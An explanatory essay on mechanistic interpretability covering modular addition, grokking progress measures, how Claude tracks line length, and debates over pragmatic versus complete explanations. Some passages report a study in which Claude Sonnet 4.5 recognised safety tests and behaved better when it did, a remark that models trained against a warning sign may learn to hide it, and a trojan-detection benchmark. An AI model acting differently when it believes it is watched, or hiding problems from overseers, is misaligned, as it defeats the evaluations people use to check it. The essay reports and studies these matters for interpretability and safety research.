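It was harder to explain what the parts compute. Some heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. These heads need only three dimensions of their internal values to select the letter, and in those dimensions the four letters sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers guessed that the corners stood for "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only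 a third to a half of the heads' effect on the loss. The heads seem to use both an item's place in the list and the particular letters A to D.

### Progress measures

To trace grokking, Nanda and colleagues used two progress measures, which track a mechanism inside the network as it forms:

- The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key-frequency terms remain in the logits.
- The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key-frequency terms are removed.

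As the network came to rely on the trigonometric method, the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. With similar measures for language models, developers might notice a dangerous ability forming before a model displays it.

Nobody appears to have built a comparable measure for a language model's training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that no study has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to large-scale pre-training. One obstacle is that calculating such a measure usually requires knowing the finished mechanism. Nanda and colleagues could calculate theirs only after training, because the key frequencies differ from run to run. For group operations, Jeong and colleagues' method predicts the relevant subspace in advance, but it starts from the group's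 multiplication table, which has no equivalent in language.

Researchers have, however, seen structures form inside language models before the abilities they support. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads began to follow grammatical relations before it improved on a grammar test, and suppressing this pattern delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had plateaued. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports a similar lag between structure and ability in transformers trained on algorithmic tasks.

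The closest thing to a progress measure for pre-training comes from *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025). The paper applied crosscoders, networks that describe the activations of several models with one shared dictionary of features, to copies of a language model saved at different stages of training. It measured how much each feature contributed to a task at each stage. This shows when a feature, such as one that detects irregular plural nouns, starts contributing to the task, but not how close a whole algorithm is to completion. The dictionary has to be shared because, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains, matching features between separate dictionaries is error-prone. Even two dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn partly different features.

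Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective, because researchers find a mechanism in the finished model and then look for it in earlier copies. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* listed predicting new capabilities as a key area for future work, and Barez and colleagues still call such forecasting underdeveloped almost two years later. They do report that activations measured before fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can help predict how well aligned the model will be afterwards. Such a forecast can be useful without explaining how the model works.

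### How Claude keeps track of line length

Researchers have had more success with curved features. Engels and colleagues had already found circles for weekdays and months when Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a much more detailed example in October 2025. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails. Unlike a person, the model can't see whether the next word will fit, because it receives only tokens, with no indication of how many characters each one contains. It has to learn the tokens' lengths, keep track of the current line's length, compare it with the usual width and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

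The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width.

Averaging Claude's internal values at each character count from 1 to 150 shows how it represents the current length. The 150 averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Ten features from a learned dictionary, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, were enough to reproduce the curve closely.

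A straight-line formula predicted the count very well, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so a simple test would have missed the curve. But storing 150 counts along a line would require either crowding neighbouring counts together or using very large values for the highest ones. A curve through several dimensions avoids both problems. Similarly, the modular addition network used several circles because 113 numbers would be crowded together on one.

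Claude can also compare two quantities by rotating a curve. It stores the usual line width on a second curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width. When the current line is nearly full, its count lines up with the line width, and the head attends strongly to the previous line break. One such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.

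The remaining space and the length of the likely next word then lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, the boundary the researchers found scored 0.91 at identifying line breaks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Several heads compute the character count together. First-layer heads estimate it from the number of tokens since the last break, at about four characters per token, and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

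Several experiments support this account. Removing the dimensions that hold the count made Claude's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Changing the count within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Claude broke the line. The researchers also used their account to find inputs that would mislead the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to software. Inserting it into ordinary prose drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted a prediction to which Claude had originally given a probability of 79%. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that caused serious disruption were mostly related to code.

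Claude's curve also has a mathematical connection to modular addition, through Fourier waves. If a model has to place many points around a circle so that each resembles only its near neighbours, but has only a few dimensions available, the best solution is to keep the strongest Fourier waves and drop the rest. Such waves explain at most 10% less of the variance in Claude's curve than the best possible set of directions of the same size. The fit is inexact partly because Claude represents long lines less precisely than short ones.

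The researchers found the curve with the help of dictionary features, though, rather than by looking for waves. They had first tried patching and probing, which trains simple classifiers to read a quantity from a model's activations, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities Claude represented. For example, they had not thought to separate the current count from the line width. They learned which quantities to look for from the dictionary features, whereas in modular addition researchers had learned this from the algebra.

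Gurnee and colleagues do not explain how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles next words made of several tokens. They describe how it chooses the next word in much less detail, in terms of features. Line breaking is also a favourable case because the task still consists of comparing numbers, even though nobody asks the model to do a sum.

It is unclear how common such curves are. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for them in how three open models represent four other ordered quantities: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of a number. They found similar curves when a model could work out the quantity from nearby tokens, but when it had to combine information from several positions or use meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. *Chasing the Counting Manifold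 in Open LLMs* tried to repeat the line-breaking study and found that model size alone did not determine how well open models predicted line breaks.

### How much of a language model can researchers explain?

Explanations of language models remain very incomplete. Anthropic's researchers had traced 36 + 59 using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of interacting features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported that these graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

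The successes can still be informative. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. But a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates at the same time. The graphs also don't show how attention patterns form, and they contain "error nodes" for whatever the features don't reproduce.

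These explanations are incomplete partly because researchers cannot test a language model on every input. In the Chinchilla study, just changing the answer letters exposed a gap in the explanation. Researchers also have no formula for the right next word of an essay, so they cannot easily tell whether the unexplained part of a model is noise or a different mechanism.

Language models are also harder to interpret because they seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. As a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers use dictionaries of features to try to separate these concepts, but the dictionaries only approximate what the neurons do.

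Other parts of a model may also compensate when researchers change one part. In Chinchilla, the two parts with the largest direct effects on the answer had a much smaller effect once the rest of the model could adjust. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation but suspected that later parts might weaken overly strong signals.

Narrower claims are much easier to establish. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for claims such as "at most three attention heads carry the answer". A set of heads carries the answer if copying their activations from another prompt usually makes the model give that prompt's answer. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the test confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits.

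They also found that equally capable models can differ inside. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, needed three heads to carry the answer when working out which of two people a sentence refers to, while five other models with the same architecture needed two. But a 2022 study of the same behaviour in GPT-2 small had found a circuit of more than two dozen heads, so identifying the heads that carry the answer does not come close to explaining how the model finds it.

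### Should researchers still aim for complete explanations?

By 2025 Nanda led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and had become much less hopeful about complete explanations. He discussed this change that July on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and host Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview calls the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". Nanda now saw a high chance that the field would be moderately important, rather than the low chance of enormous importance he had once seen. He thought models were too complex and messy for researchers to guarantee, for example, that a model was not deceptive, and he didn't expect any other method to guarantee this either.

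Nanda still thought partial understanding was valuable for testing and monitoring models. In his team's experiments, simple probes detected harmful requests better than more sophisticated methods. He also described how easily researchers become overconfident, using his work with Chughtai and Chan on groups as an example. Two later papers had corrected that work, and he said of the later one, "I think I believe the third paper, but I'm not entirely sure."

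In December 2025 the team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team described near-complete reverse-engineering as still "far out of reach" and said it would focus on problems that matter for the safety of future AI, measure progress on concrete test tasks, and try the simplest methods first.

The team's main example was an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing safety tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%, so they learned something important about the model without explaining how it recognised tests.

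The statement also criticised the team's earlier work on sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries that Engels and colleagues used to find the calendar circles. The team had spent much of 2024 improving them and had judged them largely by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations, which did not show whether they were useful. The team also predicted that detectors built from them would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly failed when tested.

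The team said it would hold projects on toy models, and even on GPT-2 small, to a higher standard, because these models might have quirks that the most advanced models lack. By that standard, another study of modular addition would need to explain convincingly how it bears on larger systems. The team did not ask others to abandon the larger aim.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal capacity, defended the aim of full understanding. Gao compared it to using a debugger, which shows a program's internal state, instead of guessing at faults from printed messages. Future AI may differ greatly from current models, and Gao argued that a safety method is more likely to keep working if researchers know why it works.

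Gao's evidence of progress comes from networks that OpenAI's researchers trained to have sparse circuits, with few connections between their parts. The researchers could explain some behaviours with about six neurons and attention channels, the individual values inside an attention head. The 2022 explanation of a similarly complex behaviour in GPT-2 small used more than two dozen whole heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the sparse networks were trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Even in these networks, neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao's next goal is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that Gao and colleagues can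 devise.

One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The reader added that if researchers settle for more reliable answers, it is unclear how their aim differs from the pragmatic one.

Another reader defended Gao's position by pointing to a limit of pragmatic methods. If developers train a model to remove a warning sign, the model may learn to hide the sign while the problem remains. Understanding the cause might let them fix the problem itself. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different objection, that interpretability methods have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't involve looking inside the model, so research survives by winning that comparison,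 even if it explains little.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both sides, proposes training AI assistants to interpret models. Such an assistant would learn to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. It would have to pass its information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect, so that the result stays understandable. The assistant might then understand far more of the model than the assistant's users do.

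The dispute was still open in late 2026. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research directions and do not prefer one for every purpose. They add that models designed to be interpretable, such as the sparse networks, make the two approaches harder to tell apart. Both sides agree that complete explanations of the most advanced models are far beyond current methods, but disagree about whether enough progress is possible to justify the effort.

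## What can a deliberately easy case show?

An easy case can prove that something is possible, but it is weak evidence about how often it is possible. People have used the success with modular addition to support three different conclusions, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Researchers can understand at least one trained network. A single success establishes this.
- Researchers can understand trained networks in general. This needs a representative sample, including networks that nobody picked for being easy.
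- The methods will keep working as networks grow. This needs a trend, with successes on larger and more complicated networks over the years.

When Nanda and colleagues wrote that it is possible to "fully" reverse engineer trained networks, they didn't specify whether they meant some networks or most. The claim holds up well for some networks, although later corrections have weakened the case for "fully". Even Stephen Casper, a prominent critic of the field's use of toy problems, considered the study thorough enough to leave little reasonable doubt about how the network works. Supporting the claim for networks in general would take far more than one example.

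### How far should one success move the odds?

A short calculation illustrates why success on an easy task is weak evidence about other networks. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that ordinary networks are understandable and that they are not. Suppose also that modular addition is so easy that researchers had a 99% chance of success if ordinary networks are understandable, and a 95% chance even if they are not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that ordinary networks are understandable, given the success:

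(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.51

The success raises this person's confidence from 50% to 51%. The table compares this with a harder test, which researchers would probably fail unless ordinary networks are understandable.

| Illustrative test | Chance of success if ordinary networks are understandable | Chance of success if they are not | Probability that they are, after a success | Probability that they are, after a failure |
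|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| Hard | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

The last column shows why easy tests are still worth running. If researchers had failed to explain a one-layer network that only adds, they would have found it hard to stay hopeful about explaining language models. The field needed to pass this test, but passing it was only weak evidence that the same methods would work on language models.

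The calculation doesn't apply to the claim that at least one network can be understood. If that were false, the chance of success would have been zero, so one success proves the claim, however easy the task was.

### Did the task only look easy afterwards?

The 95% in the calculation should be the chance a well-informed person would have given in 2022, before anyone knew the answer. A defender of the result can therefore accuse sceptics of hindsight. The trigonometric identities are familiar from school, so the solution looks obvious once someone has pointed them out.

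Nanda had not expected it, and some details surprised him even after he had read the algorithm off the weights. Attention heads were the obvious place for the network to multiply, and he was very surprised that it also multiplied using neurons that only replace negative values with zero. If informed people in 2022 would have put the chance of success at 90% in the favourable case and 60% in the unfavourable one, success would have raised the probability of the favourable case from 50% to 60%, a modest change but much more than one percentage point.

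However, someone can be surprised by an algorithm and still have expected that there was one to find. In 2022 there were already reasons to expect one, since other researchers had published plots in which the numbers formed a circle. Nanda also mentions in a footnote that a friend independently came up with the same algorithm while exploring grokking. It is therefore fair to accuse anyone who calls the solution obvious of hindsight, but that accusation is weaker against someone who says only that researchers were likely to find a solution.

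### Nanda's review of his own result

Nanda assessed the work in a comment on his and Lieberum's original post. He wrote it for *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, in which members of the online forum LessWrong looked back at posts from 2022. The comment probably dates from December 2023 or early January 2024, about a year after the paper appeared.

He was proud of the research and thought its main contribution was to prove that mechanistic interpretability is possible at all, by recovering a nontrivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He considered the algorithm itself and the insights into grokking much less interesting. He also valued the paper's effect on the field, since at least one researcher he had mentored entered it because of this work. The paper had more than 100 citations within a year, but he discounted many because they cited it only to show that the field exists.

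Nanda thought people often overrated the results. He said the network was "unusually easy" to interpret because it was small and its task was clean. His techniques were too specific to modular addition and Fourier analysis to be very useful on real models, though he hoped they would help explain how language models add. He also warned against relying on grokking to explain how language models learn, because it depends on very particular training settings.

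He added that people underestimate how much harder real models are to interpret, even a language model with a single layer. The modular addition network also has one layer, so depth cannot explain the difference. The language model is probably harder because its task is broader and lacks exact answers.

Nanda concluded that interpreting networks trained on algorithmic tasks was "largely played out". His ultimate aim was to reverse engineer artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He thought that even small language models were decent stand-ins for such AI, but that networks trained on algorithmic tasks were not, unless the task was designed to capture a property of real models that researchers care about. He also saw little value in further demonstrations that such networks can be understood, which makes sense because one example was enough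 to prove the claim he thought the paper had proved.

His hope about addition came true when researchers found Fourier features in several language models. But "played out" now looks too strong. When he wrote the comment, nobody had explained how the network's MLP multiplies, and later studies of the same small tasks exposed mistakes that careful ablation tests had missed. Those studies were valuable mainly because they taught researchers about checking an explanation.

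### Casper's case against toy problems

In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), Casper, who also set the 2023 puzzle about a hidden labelling rule, divides interpretability work into proposing a hypothesis about what a network does and testing it. He thinks testing may be manageable, but he compares proposing hypotheses to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that produce a required behaviour. Program synthesis is very difficult and doesn't yet scale to large problems.

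On a toy task, a person can find the right hypothesis by hand because the program is short. But Casper argues that people shouldn't use deep learning for a problem if they can easily write a program for it, and that the networks that matter are those that have learned something nobody knows how to program. He therefore expects solving toy problems by hand to help with real networks no more than solving toy program-synthesis problems by hand would help with real program synthesis. He thinks interpretability will become practically useful only if researchers automate the search for hypotheses.

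This argument confuses a program that solves the task with the program that the network uses. Anyone can write a program for modular addition that adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, but that program would have been wrong as a hypothesis about the network. Similarly, in the research on permutations, two teams who knew the mathematics well proposed different algorithms for the same kind of network. Proposing hypotheses is easier for toy tasks, but still not trivial.

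One commenter objected that in a huge number of cases in science, toy problems have led to theories that helped with real ones. Casper accepted this but replied that toy problems in interpretability seem fundamentally more tractable than real ones, and that work on them should eventually lead to tools good enough to compete with other engineering methods. He saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of research on circuits.

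His reply concerns whether the methods will scale, so he is right to ask for a trend. The six years he had in mind ended in early 2023, before most of the work on language models. Researchers have since traced parts of much larger models and used a direction inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 to study how recognising that it was being tested affected its behaviour. The Claude study is closer to the practical use Casper wanted, but it didn't explain the model's algorithm, so it doesn't continue the kind of work done on modular addition.

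### Choosing what to explain after looking

Casper also complained that papers on toy tasks seldom explained how the researchers had chosen those tasks. He compared the danger to p-hacking in statistics, where researchers try many analyses and report one that worked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only one task in ten produces a network people can read, and that ten teams each try a different task. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If only successful teams publish, readers will probably see a success but won't know how many attempts failed.

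Nanda chose this problem before he knew that the network would be readable, so his choice was not p-hacking of this kind. He calls the choice semi-accidental, and says he took up the project on holiday because he was interested in grokking, which other researchers already wanted explained.

Some selection happened anyway. The 2022 write-up describes four small tasks that networks learn abruptly: modular addition, five-digit addition, completing a repeated sequence and picking out the largest number in a list. Nanda had fully explained only modular addition, although he considered the network that picks out the largest number extremely easy to interpret and had just not written it up. Modular addition then became the field's standard example because the explanation was so good, so treating it as typical means generalizing from a case selected for its success.

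Stander and colleagues point to a form of selection that can occur even if researchers try only one task. They write that toy projects have succeeded largely because "a distinct ground truth circuit" emerged, reflecting the task's true structure. Researchers cannot count on this when the task has no known structure. They also analyzed only networks that had grokked and answered every unseen pair correctly, because such networks often have cleaner circuits. This is a sensible way to find an algorithm, but it leaves out networks that learned the task less cleanly.

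One remedy is for someone else to choose the target. Casper did this with his puzzle, and ARC did it by publishing a network that its own researchers had failed to explain. Casper also helped develop a benchmark, which he discussed with Filan (2023), that tests whether interpretability tools can find trojans, hidden behaviours deliberately planted in a network. The people who planted the trojan know what a tool should find, so researchers keep one of the main advantages of modular addition, a known answer, without needing such a simple task.

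### Slightly harder networks or much larger ones?

Nanda advised moving from algorithmic tasks to language models. ARC argues that researchers who want complete explanations moved too soon, and have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. They will probably never completely understand a language model with billions of parameters until they can do the same fairly easily for a model with a few hundred.

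ARC adds that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. A complete explanation of a language model would therefore have to cover that ability too.

ARC suggests that one reason for the neglect is confusion about what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean. This matters most for small networks, because someone who has found the main idea behind one may reasonably think the job is done unless they have a standard by which the explanation is still incomplete. ARC's standard is an accurate estimate of the network's performance derived from its weights, which makes the remaining gaps visible.

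AlgZoo's larger networks resemble the hard test in the earlier calculation. ARC hopes they will either help researchers make small networks easy to understand or show how difficult the problem is. So far no one has fully explained the 432-parameter network, but this is only mild evidence that networks in general can't be understood, because few people have published attempts and ARC's standard is stricter than the one Nanda and colleagues had to meet.

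ARC's argument is weak in using size as a measure of difficulty, since the modular addition network is hundreds of times larger and much easier to read. Nanda gave a possible reason in the 2022 write-up, where he listed spare capacity as a limitation of the result. The modular addition network has many neurons doing roughly the same job. A language model can always use another circuit to predict text slightly better, so it has to use its parameters efficiently. AlgZoo's networks also have little spare capacity, and in this respect they may resemble language models more than the modular addition network does. A language model may still find the second-largest number by a completely different method, so explaining an AlgZoo network would not explain how the language model does it. ARC's case is stronger as an argument about methods, because a method that cannot fully explain a network of 16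 neurons is unlikely to fully explain one with millions.

The disagreement also depends on the goal. Nanda's team later gave up on complete explanations, and researchers who want partial ones can study language models directly. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who defends interpretability against its sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also wants researchers to analyse problems that matter. He criticises the habit of choosing only toy problems that illustrate a method and hoping someone else will find a use for it. But he also argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques eventually, so a toy problem could still be worth studying if it produced such a theory.

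### Is modular addition a fruit fly?

Another defence compares modular addition to a model organism, a species that biologists study because it is convenient and they expect the findings to hold for other species. Fruit flies are simpler than people, but they breed quickly, and much of what geneticists learned from them about genes and chromosomes also holds for humans. The 2022 write-up similarly suggested using the modular addition network to study how networks learn to generalise.

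Biologists have reason to expect findings about flies to apply to humans, because both inherited many of the same genes from common ancestors. Modular addition networks and language models share some building blocks and a general method of training, but the Fourier features seem to come mainly from the task, and addition is a small part of what language models do. Whether the comparison with flies holds therefore depends on which findings have transferred to language models.

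Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a useful standard they call fruitfulness. An explanation is fruitful if it accounts for observations that researchers did not have when they devised it and is useful beyond the problem it was meant to solve. They compare this to machine learning, where a network's score on examples it has never seen matters more than its score on its training examples. The new observations can resemble the old ones, or researchers can look for cases that might prove the explanation wrong.

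By this standard, finding the same algorithm in another modular addition network is a mild test. Stronger evidence of transfer would be a specific prediction about a different kind of network, made before anyone looked inside it, that could have turned out wrong. Researchers should also have been unlikely to make that prediction without the work on modular addition. The success of ablation in language models doesn't qualify, because researchers didn't need modular addition to think of removing parts of a network. The table applies these criteria to four ideas that came from the small networks or drew on them.

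| Idea | What happened in language models |
|---|---|
| Language models add using Fourier features | Confirmed in several models |
| Language models add months by moving round a circle of twelve | Wrong for Llama-3.1-8B, the model studied most closely |
| Networks learn each circuit abruptly, even when overall performance improves smoothly | Undecided |
| Measuring a mechanism during training can reveal an ability before it appears | No comparable measure exists for a language model's training |

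The idea about addition is the best example of transfer from small networks to language models. The August 2022 write-up included the question of whether language models use Fourier-style algorithms, especially for addition, and suggested a way to look for them. Two years later, researchers reported Fourier features in how a language model does addition. The failure with months also supports the research programme in one way, because it shows that studying small networks produced ideas specific enough to be proved wrong.

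The idea about abrupt learning came from several toy tasks. When Nanda trained a network to add five-digit numbers, he split its loss into six parts, one for each digit of the answer. Each part fell sharply at a different time, and with 15-digit numbers he saw 16 drops. He speculated that a language model's smooth improvement is the sum of many such drops, too small to notice individually. When he later reviewed his own work, he still thought this idea needed much more evidence from real models.

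Ayonrinde and Jaburi count practical usefulness as an especially important kind of fruitfulness, so their standard is close to what Casper asked for. Modular addition does less well by this standard. The one clear success in the table concerns arithmetic, which ordinary software already does perfectly, and research on the small networks did not lead researchers to the curve that Claude uses to track the length of a line.

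Modular addition has also been useful in a way that doesn't require its findings to transfer. Researchers know these networks well enough to use them to check their tests. Wu and colleagues, for example, showed that modular addition networks also passed the tests for the coset algorithm, even though researchers already knew the coset explanation was false for these networks. Researchers studying a language model would have had no comparable network to check against.
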